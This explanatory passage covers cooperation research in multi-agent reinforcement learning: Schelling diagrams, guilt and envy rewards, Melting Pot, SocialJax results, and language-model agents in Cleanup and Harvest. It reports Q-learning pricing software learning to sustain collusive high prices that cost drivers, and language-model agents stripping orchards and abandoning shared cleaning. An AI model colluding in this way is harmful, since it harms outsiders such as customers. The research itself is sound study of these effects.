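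A two-by-two matrix can show only two players. For larger games, a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots what one player earns against the number of others who cooperate, with one line for cooperating and one for defecting. In the three-player public goods game, for example, as the number of other contributors rises from zero to two, a player earns 5, 10 and 15 by contributing, and 10, 15 and 20 by keeping the points. There is fear if the line for defecting is higher at the left end, where few others cooperate, and greed if it is higher at the right end, where many do. This game has both fear and greed because the line for defecting is higher at both ends.

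Hughes and colleagues had to force agents into each role to draw the diagrams for their two worlds. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean. Both worlds were social dilemmas. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that Cleanup was also a social dilemma for human players, after dividing them into cooperators and defectors at a contribution level of 76.

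### Guilt and envy

Ordinary learners did badly in both worlds, so Hughes and colleagues gave them a dislike of inequality. They started from a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player with payoff r who faces N − 1 others gets

r − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

A comparison counts as 0 in the first average when the player is level with or ahead of the other, and as 0 in the second when the player is level or behind. Hughes and colleagues compare α to envy and β to guilt. In the original table, a lone defector is 5 points ahead and gets 5 − 5β, so cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator if β is above 0.4. Enough guilt therefore turns the Prisoners' Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. A lone cooperator gets −5α, so envy only makes being exploited worse.

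Agents in a simulated world earn their points at different times, so the researchers compared running totals that slowly fade. This means even a small β can have a large effect. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If the totals faded by 2% per step, for example, being one apple ahead would reduce an agent's reward by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points over time, more than the apple is worth.

Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two of the five agents began cleaning regularly and the group collected far more apples. Most of the group had to have guilt, because agents without it could exploit the others. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, and envy was much more effective. Agents in these worlds could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50, and a single envious agent fined the others enough to stop them from overharvesting. Envy, which is useless in the matrix game, becomes useful when agents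 can punish each other, though the group lost a huge number of points to fines.

Hughes and colleagues think these feelings help mainly because they arrive early. An agent that overharvests may never connect its actions to damage that appears much later, but guilt or a fine follows almost at once. When they delayed the guilt in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared, which supports this explanation.

### Partners the agents have never met

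Agents that have trained together may cooperate only because they are used to each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this. Agents can train in a world without limit, but in the test they share it with unfamiliar agents that the researchers trained separately. The first version had 21 worlds and more than 80 tests.

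In one of the simulated worlds, eight players collect C (cooperate) and D (defect) tokens. When two players meet, they play the Prisoners' Dilemma matrix game, and each chooses C or D with probability equal to that token's share of their collection. A player with three C tokens and one D token cooperates with probability 3/4. Players can try to see what others are collecting and react before they meet.

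Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained on the group's reward. The group-reward agents did worse overall because they had only learned to cooperate with other cooperators, so unfamiliar defectors exploited them. But in Cleanup, they were the only agents that did clearly better than random.

Agents can also score well without cooperating. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an extended version of Melting Pot, and the organisers tested their agents in 51 new situations. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues found in *Beyond the high score* (2025) that the top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation wasn't needed, while some lower-ranked agents were better at cooperating. The winner used hard-coded rules for particular worlds. In a later contest, few language-model agents did well across different kinds of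 situation, according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine of these worlds so that training runs at least 50 times faster. They trained independent learners with a standard policy gradient method and varied w, the weight an agent gives to each point of another's reward, as in the earlier example of Tanya and Cinque. The table shows average returns, and the last row is for a version of the token game.

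| World | w = 0 | w = 1/4 | w = 1/2 | w = 3/4 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Prisoners' Dilemma with tokens | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Selfish learners did worst in every row, and in Cleanup they earned nothing. In the original matrix, cooperation becomes dominant once w is above 2/3, and raising w further does no harm. But in Cleanup, agents that valued everyone's rewards equally earned only about half as much as agents at w = 1/2. An agent that gets the same reward for every apple anyone eats has trouble telling which of its actions helped, and its reward can go up even when it does nothing.

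Agents may also earn a high total reward but divide it unfairly. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) tested four agents trained on the group's reward in Cleanup, and found that one learned to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put eight recent language models into versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. The agents had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste, or how much each colour of apple was worth when unripe, ripe or overripe. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules and kept notes from one trial to the next.

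Most models learned the rules and did better in the second trial than in the first. In Cleanup, however, nearly every team relied on fewer and fewer cleaners over time, as agents noticed that the water stayed clean without their help. In Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last much longer than the other models did, but from the third trial on, most of its copies concluded that holding back wasn't worth it.

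The researchers then put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning. The team collected more apples than any team of identical models except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had in that team. This comparison doesn't show that cleaning was a sacrifice, although Guo and colleagues describe Claude as giving up reward for the rest of the team. Two of the other models had almost stopped cleaning, and without clean water nobody gets any apples, so Claude might have earned even less if it had stopped too. If so, the game is Chicken, where cooperating is the best response to defectors.

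In Harvest, Claude gave up on restraint, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". The team stripped the orchard as fast as the weaker models had on their own. Each model played only three sets of hidden rules per world, so small differences between models mean little.

### Where the Prisoners' Dilemma is a poor baseline

The Prisoners' Dilemma assumes that somebody knows the payoffs. In a simulated world, researchers have to estimate them from policies they have chosen, and a different choice can change the estimates. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's scores for the Coin Game, a defector gains 41 points against a cooperator. In Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagram for their version, an agent does better by cooperating when its partner cooperates. The two versions also differ in other ways, but each result depends as much on the particular pair of policies as on the game. Language models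 in a world with hidden rules don't know the payoffs either, and an agent may strip an orchard because it hasn't yet learned how apples grow.

Some of the problems are more about coordination than temptation. Guo and colleagues found fear but no greed in all three of their Harvest worlds, so an agent does best to hold back if everyone else does, as in a Stag Hunt with more players. A single agent that overharvests can ruin the open map, so the group needs assurance that nobody will, and penalties may matter less than they would in a Prisoners' Dilemma. Cleanup did show greed, and its apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned. Agents in Cleanup also have to settle who cleans, a problem that doesn't arise in the two-action game.

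#### When cooperation harms outsiders

The payoff table also includes only the players' outcomes. Tanya and Cinque get their best joint outcome by staying silent, but the bank they robbed would presumably prefer that they confess.

Competing firms are a more common example. Suppose two petrol stations serve ten drivers and can each earn 3 or 5 from every driver, depending on their price. If both charge the high price, each earns 25. If both charge the low price, each earns 15. If only one charges the low price, it gets all the drivers and earns 30, and the other earns nothing. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high. By cooperating, the stations earn 20 more in total, all of it from the drivers. If two of the drivers stop buying at the high price, the stations gain only 10 in total, while the other eight drivers pay 16 more between them and two go without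 petrol.

This is a practical worry because many firms now let software set their prices. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers did so by 2015. The paper cites two main pieces of evidence that such software can keep prices high. In simulated markets, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learners learned to sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing each other, without being told to. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017, and found that adopting it raised profit margins only if several competitors used it.

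The German finding fits the idea that the programs learned to avoid competing. It is difficult to explain if the software is simply better at setting prices, since a station should then gain even if it is the only one using it. Higher margins mean that drivers pay more, but they don't show how the programs avoided competing. The programs may have punished price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, or kept prices high because of mistaken estimates, as in spontaneous coupling.

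A researcher who scores learners by how often they cooperate would count these high prices as a success. Melting Pot partly addresses this problem by also measuring how the agents under test affect the earnings of the unfamiliar agents around them. That wouldn't be enough for the petrol stations, because the drivers aren't players and a researcher would have to add them to the model.

### The case for keeping the simple game

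Leibo and colleagues accept that researchers should use the simpler of two models when both lead to the same conclusions. The two-action game also has advantages over the simulated worlds.

We can solve the two-action game exactly. A few lines of algebra are enough to find how patient players must be for tit-for-tat to work, and Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners in self-play can learn the Pavlov strategy. Hughes and colleagues say that in simulated worlds like theirs, it isn't feasible to work out analytically which policies count as cooperating.

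Results from the two-action game are also easy to compare. Two teams that use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 are studying the same game. In simulated worlds, the name "Harvest" can refer to one where agents remove each other for 25 steps or one where they pay to fine each other, and the difference affects how the group behaves. Simulated worlds also take a lot of computing time. A billion steps of the Coin Game took about 150 or 1,300 hours with two older tools, though Guo and colleagues reduced this to three hours.

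Failure is also easier to interpret in the two-action game. Playing C takes no skill, so a pair that settles on 1 point each has failed to cooperate. A group that earns nothing in Cleanup may be free-riding, or its members may never have learned to clean. Melting Pot includes a cooking game in which the players all want the same thing, and none of the agents that Leibo and colleagues first tested did better than random play, even in training. Without a simple game for comparison, it would be easy to mistake such a failure for the effect of a social dilemma.

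### Which conclusions carry over

The main result from the matrix game largely holds in simulated worlds and markets. Independent learners that follow only their own rewards usually miss much of the possible gain, and they do better if they value each other's rewards. Unconditional cooperators are still easy to exploit, but a partner that retaliates and then forgives can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, at least in the Coin Game.

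Patience helps cooperation in the repeated matrix game, but it does not necessarily do so in simulated worlds. In both Gathering and Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more. In Gathering, shooting a rival takes time now and brings in apples later, so it appeals most to a patient agent. The agents also acted only on what they could currently see, so they could not retaliate for past attacks. In the matrix game, patience supports cooperation because players who defect can expect retaliation later.

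Counting cooperative acts also becomes less reliable. Guo and colleagues trained agents in the open Harvest map to favour the others' rewards over their own. These agents left more apples on the trees than agents trained on the group's total reward, so by that measure they were more cooperative. But they collected 255 apples' worth of reward, compared with 420 for the agents trained on the group's total, because each left apples for others who were doing the same.
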